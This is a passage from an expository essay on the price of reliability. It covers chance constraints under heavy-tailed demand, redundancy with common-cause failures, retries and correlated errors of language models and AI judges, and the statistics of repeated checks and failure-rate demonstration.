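The constant v is the lowest cost in a limiting problem that does not contain δ. It depends on the unit costs, the shape of the network and how the demands move together. None of these affects the growth rate, which depends on the heaviest single tail and on r. The best plan also approaches fixed proportions, so a planner who raises an already high floor mostly scales up the same plan.

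The theorem describes the total cost. It determines the average price over a long stretch of the curve, but the price at a particular floor can be above or below the trend, as it is between one copy and the next.

Deo and Murthy tested the formula on a transport problem with 5 factories, 50 distribution centers and 100 routes. The planner chooses how much capacity to build at each factory and how much to ship along each route, and pays for both. The floor applies to all the centers together, so a shortage at any one of them counts as failure. Demands were independent, with each center's average drawn at random between 1 and 2. Deo and Murthy found the lowest cost at a range of floors for demand distributions with increasingly heavy tails.

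With gamma-distributed demand, whose tail is close to exponential, the cost rose linearly with ln(1/δ), as it does for copies. With Weibull demand, where a shape parameter γ controls the tail, the cost followed ln(1/δ) raised to the power 1/γ, so it rose faster when γ was smaller. With power-law demand, using the same formula as the reserve in the table and an index of 3, the cost followed δ^(−1/3) − 1. Common solvers could not handle the joint version of the power-law problem exactly, so that result relies on upper and lower bounds for the cost.

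The formula predicted the growth rate of costs better than their level. Under the joint floor, actual costs differed visibly from v × Q(p), and the gap narrowed when each center had its own floor. Deo and Murthy attribute the gap to smaller terms that arise because there are many ways to fail. These terms drop out in the limit.

These terms matter at realistic floors, as a rough calculation shows. With 50 similar centers, each may fail with probability at most about δ/50. For an exponential tail, this adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to ln(1/δ), which is 6.9 at a 99.9% floor. The extra centers therefore raise the required quantile by more than half at 99.9%, even though their relative effect vanishes as the floor approaches one. The theorem is a safer guide to the added cost of another nine in the floor than to the total cost.

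### What a doubled budget buys

The theorem can also be used in reverse, to find the failure probability a larger budget can reach. If r is 1, doubling the budget doubles the quantile the plan can cover. A normal tail falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so doubling z multiplies the exponent by four, and the failure probability falls from δ to about δ⁴. A power-law tail with index 3 falls as x⁻³, so doubling x divides the failure probability by about 2³, to δ/8. Deo and Murthy's general rules for the new failure probability are δ^(2^(γ/r)) for light tails and 2^(−γ/r) × δ for heavy tails.

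*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* describes the power-law case as one in which "proportional enlargements" translate into "proportional likelihoods". In one of its examples, a reinsurance company must set aside the smallest fund that keeps all its clients solvent with probability 1 − δ. The clients have power-law losses and also owe money to one another. Doubling such a fund only divides the failure probability by a roughly constant factor, however large the fund already is.

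Both rules are approximations that improve as δ shrinks. Starting from a 99.9% floor, doubling the normal reserve from 3.09 to 6.18 standard deviations reduces the failure probability to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the rule gives 10⁻¹². Doubling the power-law reserve from 9 to 18 reduces it to 1 in 6,859, while the rule gives 1 in 8,000. The normal rule is off by a factor of about 300, but that hardly affects the comparison with the power law.

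The contrast also appears at ordinary levels of reliability. In a 30-center version of the transport problem, Deo and Murthy fitted a plan to 1,000 observations of demand, aiming for 80% reliability, then multiplied the whole plan by larger and larger factors. With light-tailed demand, the original plan cost 101 and met all demand 73% of the time. At 1.9 times the cost, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and at 2.9 times the cost, 99.999%. Over the last part of that range, each additional 20 units of cost cut the failure probability to about a third of its previous value.

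The heavy-tailed version used a separate floor for each center, so its cost levels aren't comparable with the light-tailed ones. Doubling the cost from 44 to 88 raised reliability only from 77% to 91.5%, and reaching 99.99% took about 34 times the original cost. In both versions, the enlarged plans cost close to the minimum for the reliability they achieved, as the theorem's fixed proportions suggest.

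Choi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to save computing time. A common way to plan under a success floor is to simulate many scenarios and require the plan to succeed in all of them, but the number of scenarios rises in proportion to 1/δ. For δ = 0.1%, one standard bound requires 7,992 scenarios even if the planner has only one number to choose. Choi and colleagues instead test a scaled-down plan. If a plan half the size succeeds in every scenario, the full plan has a margin of a factor of two. With that margin and a normal tail, the required number of scenarios grows only as δ^(−1/4), and the full plan still meets the floor once δ is small enough. The method relies on tails at least as light as the Weibull family, because with a power law the same margin reduces the number of scenarios by only a constant factor.

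### When the planner doubts the distribution

These growth rates assume that the planner knows how quickly the tail falls, and misjudging an individual tail can change the growth rate itself. Deo and Murthy prove that a wrong assumption about how the demands move together changes the planned cost by at most a constant factor.

A cautious planner may therefore want the floor to hold for every distribution within some distance of the best estimate, an approach called distributionally robust optimization. The cost of this caution depends heavily on how the planner measures distance. A popular choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the planner allows a divergence of η, meeting the floor costs about as much as meeting an ordinary floor with a permitted failure of

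δ × exp(−η/δ)

With δ at 0.001 and η at 0.1, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The normal reserve in the table would rise from 3.1 to about 14, and the power-law reserve from 9 to about 3 × 10¹⁵.

In the transport example, the effect was already large at much lower floors. With η at 0.1 and light-tailed demand, the robust plan cost 33% more than the ordinary one at a 95% floor and 120% more at 99.2%. With heavy-tailed demand, it cost 235% more at 95% and 9,067% more at 99.2%.

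Another common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Any set of distributions defined this way includes some with power-law tails, because moving a tiny amount of probability a long way counts as a small change. Even a planner whose best estimate is a normal distribution then faces costs that grow at a power-law rate. If the planner instead treats the distribution of each demand as known and allows for doubt only about how the demands vary together, the added cost stays within a constant factor.

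Some planners replace the floor with conditional value at risk, a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It requires the average result in the worst δ share of cases to be acceptable. This changes the growth rate much less. For light tails, Deo and Murthy find that the relative extra cost shrinks to zero as the floor approaches one. For a power law with index 3, the condition raises the cost by half, however high the floor.

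### Reliability by doing less

Blanchet and colleagues study a problem in which the agent improves its chances by attempting less, instead of buying more as it has so far. Here the agent is a firm that chooses how much to invest in several risky activities, each of which earns profit in proportion to its size and exposes the firm to random losses. The firm wants as much profit as possible, but the probability that its losses exceed a fixed limit must be at most δ.

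With one activity, the firm takes a position of size x and loses x times a random amount L. If the limit is 1, the firm can take a position of at most 1/Q(p), where Q(p) is now the quantile of L. The position therefore shrinks by the same factor by which a reserve would grow. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the profit also shrinks at this rate when the firm has many activities whose losses may rise together. Deo and Murthy's theorem covers such problems when r is set to −1.

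Suppose the largest position earns a profit of 1, and L exceeds any level l above 1 with probability l⁻³. The best profit under the floor is then δ^(1/3), which is 0.1 at a 99.9% floor and 0.01 at 99.9999%. The cost of reliability is the profit that the firm gives up, 1 − δ^(1/3), so the price is

λ = δ^(−2/3) / 3

The price rises from 33 at the 99.9% floor to 3,333 at 99.9999%, and is infinite at certainty. The total cost is still finite because a is 2/3. It has to be finite, since the firm can't give up more than its whole profit.

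If L has a normal tail, the profit is about 1/z. It falls slowly, from 0.32 at the 99.9% floor to 0.21 at 99.9999%, and approaches zero only as δ does. The price is about 1/(δz³), which has an exponent of exactly 1, like the copies and the normal reserve, but the slowly growing factor z³ keeps the total cost finite.

The firm can reach certainty this way because it succeeds whenever its losses stay within the limit, so holding no position guarantees success. An ambulance service can't reach its patients more reliably by sending out fewer ambulances. An agent that has to avoid some event can usually reach certainty at a finite cost by giving up the activity that risks it, but an agent that has to accomplish something may not have that option.

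### When the price stays bounded

A price that stays bounded all the way to certainty requires more than a finite total, as the curve 10 − 9√δ shows. For a reserve, the formula λ = k/f(Q(p)) gives the exact condition, which is that the density of demand must stay above some positive level as demand approaches its maximum. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10, the cost curve is

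C = 10 − 9δ

and the price is 9 at every floor. Certainty costs 10, the same as on the curve 10 − 9√δ. The only difference is how often demand comes close to its maximum.

The price is also bounded when the agent has only a finite list of plans, as with plans A, B and C earlier, or when it can detect a failure in time and correct it for a fixed cost R. In the second case, the agent can remove any remaining failure probability δ at an expected cost of Rδ, so it never has to pay more than R per unit of added success probability. This holds only if the repair always succeeds and the agent measures cost as an average over all runs.

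A bounded price can still be enormous. Suppose k and σ are both 1, and demand follows a normal distribution cut off at six standard deviations above its average. The density at that ceiling is about 6 in a billion, so the price rises to a maximum of roughly 165 million, but the total cost of complete certainty is 6.

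## Buying redundancy: copies, retries and shared faults

With independent copies, each extra nine of reliability requires one more device. Rerunning an AI coding agent after it fails can add much less reliability than independent attempts would. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models eight attempts at each of 280 programming projects, every one a chain of 20 requests that build on earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a project in 53.2% of attempts. If its attempts failed independently, at least one of the eight would succeed on more than 99% of projects, but at least one succeeded on only 63.9%.

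On more than a third of the projects, then, all eight attempts failed together. Reliability engineers have a simple model of such shared faults.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model divides each copy's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike all the copies at once, such as a design error or a bad maintenance procedure. The rest strike each copy independently. If a copy fails with probability q, the probability that all n copies fail is about

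δ = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 10% and β at 5%, this becomes 0.005 + 0.095ⁿ. Each copy still costs 1.

| Copies | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability with β = 5% | Cost per unit of probability added by the last copy, β = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 122 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.508% | 1,289 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% | 13,566 |
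| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% | 142,802 |

The second copy helps almost as much as before, but the failure probability then stalls at 0.5%. No number of copies reaches 99.9%. If the agent could buy fractions of a copy, the shadow price would be

λ ≈ 0.42 / (δ − 0.005)

This is the curve for independent copies, shifted so that the price becomes infinite at 99.5% instead of 100%. At a floor of 99.49%, the price is about 4,250, compared with 85 for independent copies. The total cost also grows without limit as the floor approaches 99.5%.

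An agent that wrongly assumes copies fail independently buys three to meet a 99.9% floor. Its actual success probability is 99.41%, so it fails almost six times as often as the floor allows.

The shared fault doesn't change what the priced agent buys. It still buys three copies when λ is 500, four when λ is 5,000 and six when λ is one million, because the value of another copy depends only on the independent failures it can prevent. The six copies now fail one time in 200 instead of one in a million.

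### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software is an extreme case. Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so for those bugs β is 100% and a second copy gives no protection. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate programmers write their own versions from the same specification and using the output that the majority of versions produce. The reliability calculations behind it assumed that the versions would fail independently.

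Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

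The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry or computer arithmetic. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when precision is limited. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

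Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and argued that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, whereas the reliability of a voting system depends on whether failures coincide. Bugs that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can cause both to fail on the same input.

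A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supported them. It used 20 programs and a development method close to the critics', and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Nobody had compared development processes in a controlled experiment, so it remained unclear how much a stricter process would reduce shared failures.

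Using different programs still made failure much less likely. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The copies example requires only one working copy, not a majority. By that standard, the published counts imply that three programs chosen at random would all fail on about one input per million, which is thousands of times the rate of one in six billion expected if failures were independent.

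Whether diversity is worth its price depends on the floor. Suppose devices of different designs cost 2 each instead of 1, fail equally often, and have a β of 0.5% instead of 5%. At a 99% floor, the agent needs three devices either way, so it should buy identical ones, which cost 3 in total instead of 6. At 99.9%, no number of identical devices is enough, but four diverse ones are, at a total cost of 8.

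The experiment also shows where the beta-factor model is too crude. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the beta-factor model allows only for single failures and the failure of the whole group. Knight and Leveson found 551 inputs on which exactly two programs failed, 343 on which exactly three failed, and none on which more than eight failed. The alpha-factor model gives each number of simultaneous failures its own probability. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear risk assessments mostly use this model or the similar multiple-Greek-letter model.

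### Paying only after a failure

Cost was always the main obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. They also make it easy to buy attempts one at a time, which changes the price of redundancy.

Suppose an attempt costs 1 and succeeds nine times in ten, and the agent can tell whether it worked. It needs a second attempt one time in ten, so allowing one costs 0.1 on average and adds 0.09 to the success probability. The price is 1.1 per unit of added probability, the same as for the first attempt and every later one. When the agent bought copies in advance, the price rose to 11 for the second copy and 111 for the third. An agent that retries until it succeeds spends 1.11 on average, although an unlucky run can cost much more.

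The price stays flat only if a failure carries no information about the next attempt. Usually a failure means the next attempt is less likely to succeed, because hard tasks fail more often than easy ones. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a workload in which half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. After one failed attempt, nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, and the average success rate drops from 50% to 18%. Huang proves that, when every attempt costs the same, the cost of each added completion never falls, and stays flat only if the remaining tasks are all equally hard.

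Huang then measured this price by replaying recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with a 2025 version of GPT-5 on 500 programming tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Tasks completed if all were equally hard | Cost per added completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 83.8% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 93.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 97.4% | $10.14 |

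An operator who values a completed task at $5 should stop after two attempts, which is the priced agent's rule with λ at $5. The average cost per completion is a poor guide to when to stop. It is still only $1.32 at four attempts, because it averages the high cost of the last few completions with the lower cost of the earlier ones.

These runs all started afresh. An agent that keeps its failed attempt in view may do worse the next time, and *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the success probability after K attempts is

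1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

If the first attempt has a 60% chance of success (p₀) and each retry after a failure has a 30% chance (p₁), the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 86%. It would be 97% if all four were independent attempts at 60%.

Retries can help one model much more than another with a similar single-attempt success rate. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1% of projects per attempt, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra. With eight attempts, it completed 77.5%, almost 14 points more than Astra.

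### From exponential to power law

When problems vary in difficulty, the average failure rate over hundreds or thousands of attempts follows a different curve from the failure rate on a single problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems and found that the average failure rate fell only as a power law, roughly k⁻ᵇ.

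In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A problem with p = 50% needs ten attempts to bring its failure probability below 0.1%. But the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all problems is 1/(k + 1) after k attempts, so the average failure rate takes 999 attempts per problem to reach 0.1%. By then, almost all remaining failures come from problems that the model solves less than 1% of the time.

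Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law depends on the hardest problems. Under mild conditions, the exponent is b exactly when the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Having more problems with tiny success rates makes b smaller and the average improve more slowly.

If an agent buys all its attempts in advance, its cost curve grows at the same rate as the power-law reserve's, with b in place of γ, and the price grows as (1/δ)^(1 + 1/b). If the agent stops at the first success, it reaches the next attempt only with probability δ, which multiplies the price by δ and lowers the exponent to 1/b. In the even-spread example, where b is 1, an agent that wants a 99.9% average success rate must buy 999 attempts in advance, but uses only about 7.5 on average if it stops at the first success. The price at that floor is about a million without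 stopping and 1,000 with it.

Some problems may be impossible for a model however often it tries. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that the chance of at least one correct answer then levels off at one minus the share of such problems. The impossible problems act like the shared fault in the beta-factor model, which also keeps the attainable maximum below one. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a problem is impossible rather than one the model would solve once in a million tries.

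### Different models, similar mistakes

Switching to a different model to get around one model's blind spots helps less than the number of available models suggests. On their first attempts, all ten of Cuadron and Gupta's models failed the same 44 of the 280 projects. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 0.2. On 19 projects, all 80 attempts failed, so even someone who could always pick out a successful attempt would have completed at most 93.2% of the projects.

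Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar limit with 67 models from 21 providers, which all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Eighteen models all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%). Chen's pool had no joint failures on 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, but all the models failed ten of them when they had to answer without seeing the options.

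The usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, can't reveal this limit. Three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and the rate at which all three are wrong together can still vary. It is 12.5% if all three are independent, 25% if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, and zero if the third is wrong exactly when the first two differ. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted joint failure about 2% of the time, less than half the actual rate.

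Pairwise figures still help show which models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agent that buys the few most accurate models may therefore get some of the most similar ones.

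A difference in brand is weak evidence that two models have different faults. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured diversity directly, by how well two models' texts compress together. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of similar ability.

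Chen also found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the majority vote was usually worse than the best member alone, because weaker models outvoted it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding models makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but the agent still has to recognize it.

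### Measuring the shared fault before promising a floor

A planner can look for a shared fault by running all the copies on tasks like the ones ahead and counting how often they all fail on the same task. An early warning sign is that each new copy removes a smaller share of the remaining failures than the last, since independent copies would each remove the same share. In the beta-factor example, the second copy removes 86%, the third 58% and the fourth 13%.

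The count also gives a confidence interval for the joint failure rate. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains valid when the count is small. For the 17 joint failures in 330 mathematics problems, the interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Its lower end is high enough to reject any floor above 97% for that set of answers, however the planner chooses among them.

Showing that the copies meet a floor takes more evidence, because the upper end of the confidence interval for their joint failure rate must be below the permitted failure probability δ. If n tests produce no joint failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so a 99.9% floor needs about 3,000 tests with no joint failure. The tests must also resemble the real tasks, and the result applies only when the agent can identify a copy that worked.

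For hardware, engineers can supplement tests with records of past failures. Under guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts search the industry's equipment failure reports for events with a common cause and use them to estimate these models' parameters. New software has no such records, and the 3/n rule would require three billion tests to show that it meets the 10⁻⁹ failure limit of some aircraft designs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

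## Buying certainty by checking

Retrying until something works helps only if the agent can recognize success. Few tests of success are perfect, but an agent that is still unsure can test again. How much testing it needs depends on what it is trying to establish. A few checks can settle whether one job came out right, but it can take millions of trials to show that a system almost never fails. In both cases, a fault in the checker can leave a doubt that no amount of further checking removes.

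### Checking one outcome repeatedly

Suppose an agent has finished a job and thinks success and failure equally likely. It has a check that gives the right answer 99% of the time. A pass is 99 times as likely after a success as after a failure, so by Bayes' rule one pass raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 99:1. If the checks err independently, a second pass raises them to 9,801:1 and a third to 970,299:1. After three passes, the agent assigns failure a probability of about one in a million.

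Each further check that passes divides the remaining doubt by about 99, so the number of checks grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the doubt the agent will accept. At that level, removing more doubt takes about 0.22/δ checks per unit of doubt removed. The corresponding rate for independent copies was 0.43/δ.

Real checks sometimes disagree. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test handles this by taking one result at a time and stopping once the odds cross a set threshold in either direction. If the check is equally accurate for successes and failures, only the lead matters, and the agent can stop when one answer is k results ahead of the other. With accuracy a, the leading answer is then right with probability

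1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)ᵏ)

and reaching that lead takes about k/(2a − 1) checks on average. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three takes 3.06 checks. At 60% accuracy, the agent needs a lead of 34 for the same confidence, which takes about 170 checks.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. The system asks a language model for one move at a time and accepts a move when it is k votes ahead of every alternative. If the model gets 99% of moves right, the formula gives about a 99% chance of a perfect run when k is four. Multiplying the number of moves by 99 adds only one to the required lead. The system completed all the moves without an error.

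Voting works here only if the right move is more likely than any single wrong one. If the model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. The system also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because they suggest that the reasoning went wrong early, which could produce the same error in many samples.

### When one fault can fool every check

Now give the 99%-accurate check a 0.1% chance of being stuck, in which case it passes everything. The agent again starts from even odds.

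| Passes in a row | Doubt if the checks err independently | Doubt if the check may be stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.103% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.11% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 49% |

The doubt settles near 0.1%, the probability that the check is stuck, and later rises again. A working check wrongly fails a good job 1% of the time, so it would pass a good job 1,000 times in a row only about 0.004% of the time. A stuck check is a more likely explanation for such a long run of passes, and it gives no information about the job.

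*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) finds the same reversal in police line-ups. In its model, a witness at an unbiased line-up identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but a biased line-up leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and guilt starts at even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a capital defendant if every judge voted to convict.

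Gunn and colleagues' other example is software that looks for large prime numbers to use in encryption. It repeats a randomized test, and in theory each repetition lowers the chance of accepting a number that isn't prime. When they account for rare computer errors, they find that some published analyses understate this chance by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

A calculation can also serve as the check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

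P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw. Ord and his coauthors think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

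They add that a second, independent argument reduces this doubt but can't remove it. The same holds for checks. An agent that has reached the flat part of the table gains nothing from running the same check a fourth time, but a different kind of check with its own 0.1% chance of being stuck could bring the doubt down to about one in a million. This requires the two checks to have unrelated faults, and the agent can doubt that too.

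AI judges show how hard it is to find checkers whose errors are unrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, although some of these items divided the annotators. If nine equally accurate judges had made independent errors, their unanimous answers would have been wrong only 0.01% of the time.

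Kohli summarizes the overlap with an effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. It can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to a panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, and gets 3.5 effective judges. The researchers caution that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and counted as only 1.4 effective judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong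 ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three strong judges alone still had a more accurate majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%).

### Demonstrating a failure rate

A regulator who has to approve a type of aircraft wants to know how often it will fail, and one successful flight reveals little about that. As with the tests for joint failures, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below δ takes about 3/δ trials without a failure, because a system failing at rate δ passes n independent trials with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = ln(20)/δ. A limit of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. Each added nine multiplies the number of trials by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the cost of checking one outcome. If each trial costs 1, the price per unit of further reduction in δ is 3/δ², so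 the exponent is 2, compared with 4/3 for the power-law reserve.

The system must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/δ trials. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/δ trials in total.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to see a failure in a flight system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Faster testing helps only when real use is slow. A system that receives one input a month could process the required number of inputs in 16 days if each took a tenth of a second in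 testing, but a flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second in real use.

Long tests can also mislead. In another of their examples, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the tester might conclude that the versions were independent.

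The limits that regulators set for aircraft are not extravagant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also show how little a modest test can add to what the tester already believes. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

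t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system has an even chance of running for as long as it already has without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving another million hours is about 0.1%.

An observer with more favorable prior beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours. The observer had already put the chance at 46% before the test.

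A good record with similar products adds some evidence. If a development method has met its target on all n previous products, and the observer began with no view of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 18 successes in 18 products, that chance is 95%. This assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones, which is hard to judge for software.

The same scarcity of evidence limits planners who work from past data. Deo and Murthy describe a 1/N barrier: without assumptions about the distribution, N observations can't identify a plan whose failure probability is below 1/N. For example, a plan that fails once in 2,000 cases would usually show no failures in 1,000 observations of demand, even if the limit were one failure in 10,000, which the plan exceeds by a factor of five.

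In their transport example with 1,000 observations, plans fitted directly to the data fell well short of the target whenever the permitted failure probability was below 1%. None had a failure probability below 0.1%, however strict the target. Scaling up a plan that the data can support gets below this limit, but the planner must then assume that demand beyond the observed range follows the pattern within it.

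According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British guideline for nuclear plants that forbids assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need higher reliability must add separate safety mechanisms.

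### What a check is worth with and without a repair

A check raises the probability of success only if its result can change what happens next. Three thousand perfect trials can show that a system is reliable without making it more reliable.

Take an agent whose job is to fill a cauldron, an example that Soares borrowed from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. There is a 1% chance that the cauldron is not full. A check misses 1% of such faults and, for now, gives no false alarms. If the agent can reliably refill the cauldron whenever the check finds a fault, the job fails only if there is a fault and the check misses it:

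1% × 1% = 0.01%

If the agent can't refill the cauldron, the same check leaves the failure probability at 1%. In 99.01% of runs the check finds nothing wrong, and the agent's doubt falls to about 0.01%. In the other 0.99% it finds a fault, and the doubt rises to 100%, so the average across all runs is still 1%. This holds for any check, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to raise or lower its belief on average.

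When refills are available, the first check adds 0.99 percentage points to the success probability. If a check costs 1 and a refill costs almost nothing, the price per unit of probability is about 101. A second, independent check can catch only the remaining 0.01%, which raises the price to about 10,100. A priced agent buys one check if λ is 1,000 and two if λ is 20,000.

Repairs can also do harm. Suppose the check gives a false alarm on 1% of full cauldrons and the agent refills after every alarm. By the second check, real faults are so rare that almost every alarm is false. If refilling a full cauldron ruins the job more than about one time in 100, the second check lowers the probability of success. A probability maximizer would then stop checking, or at least stop acting on single alarms, even if checking used no resources.

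Debugging, which pairs trials with repairs, shows the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that almost 12 times as much testing of a command and control system raised its estimated average time between failures by a factor of only 3.6. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In a study they cite of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce faults, and some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

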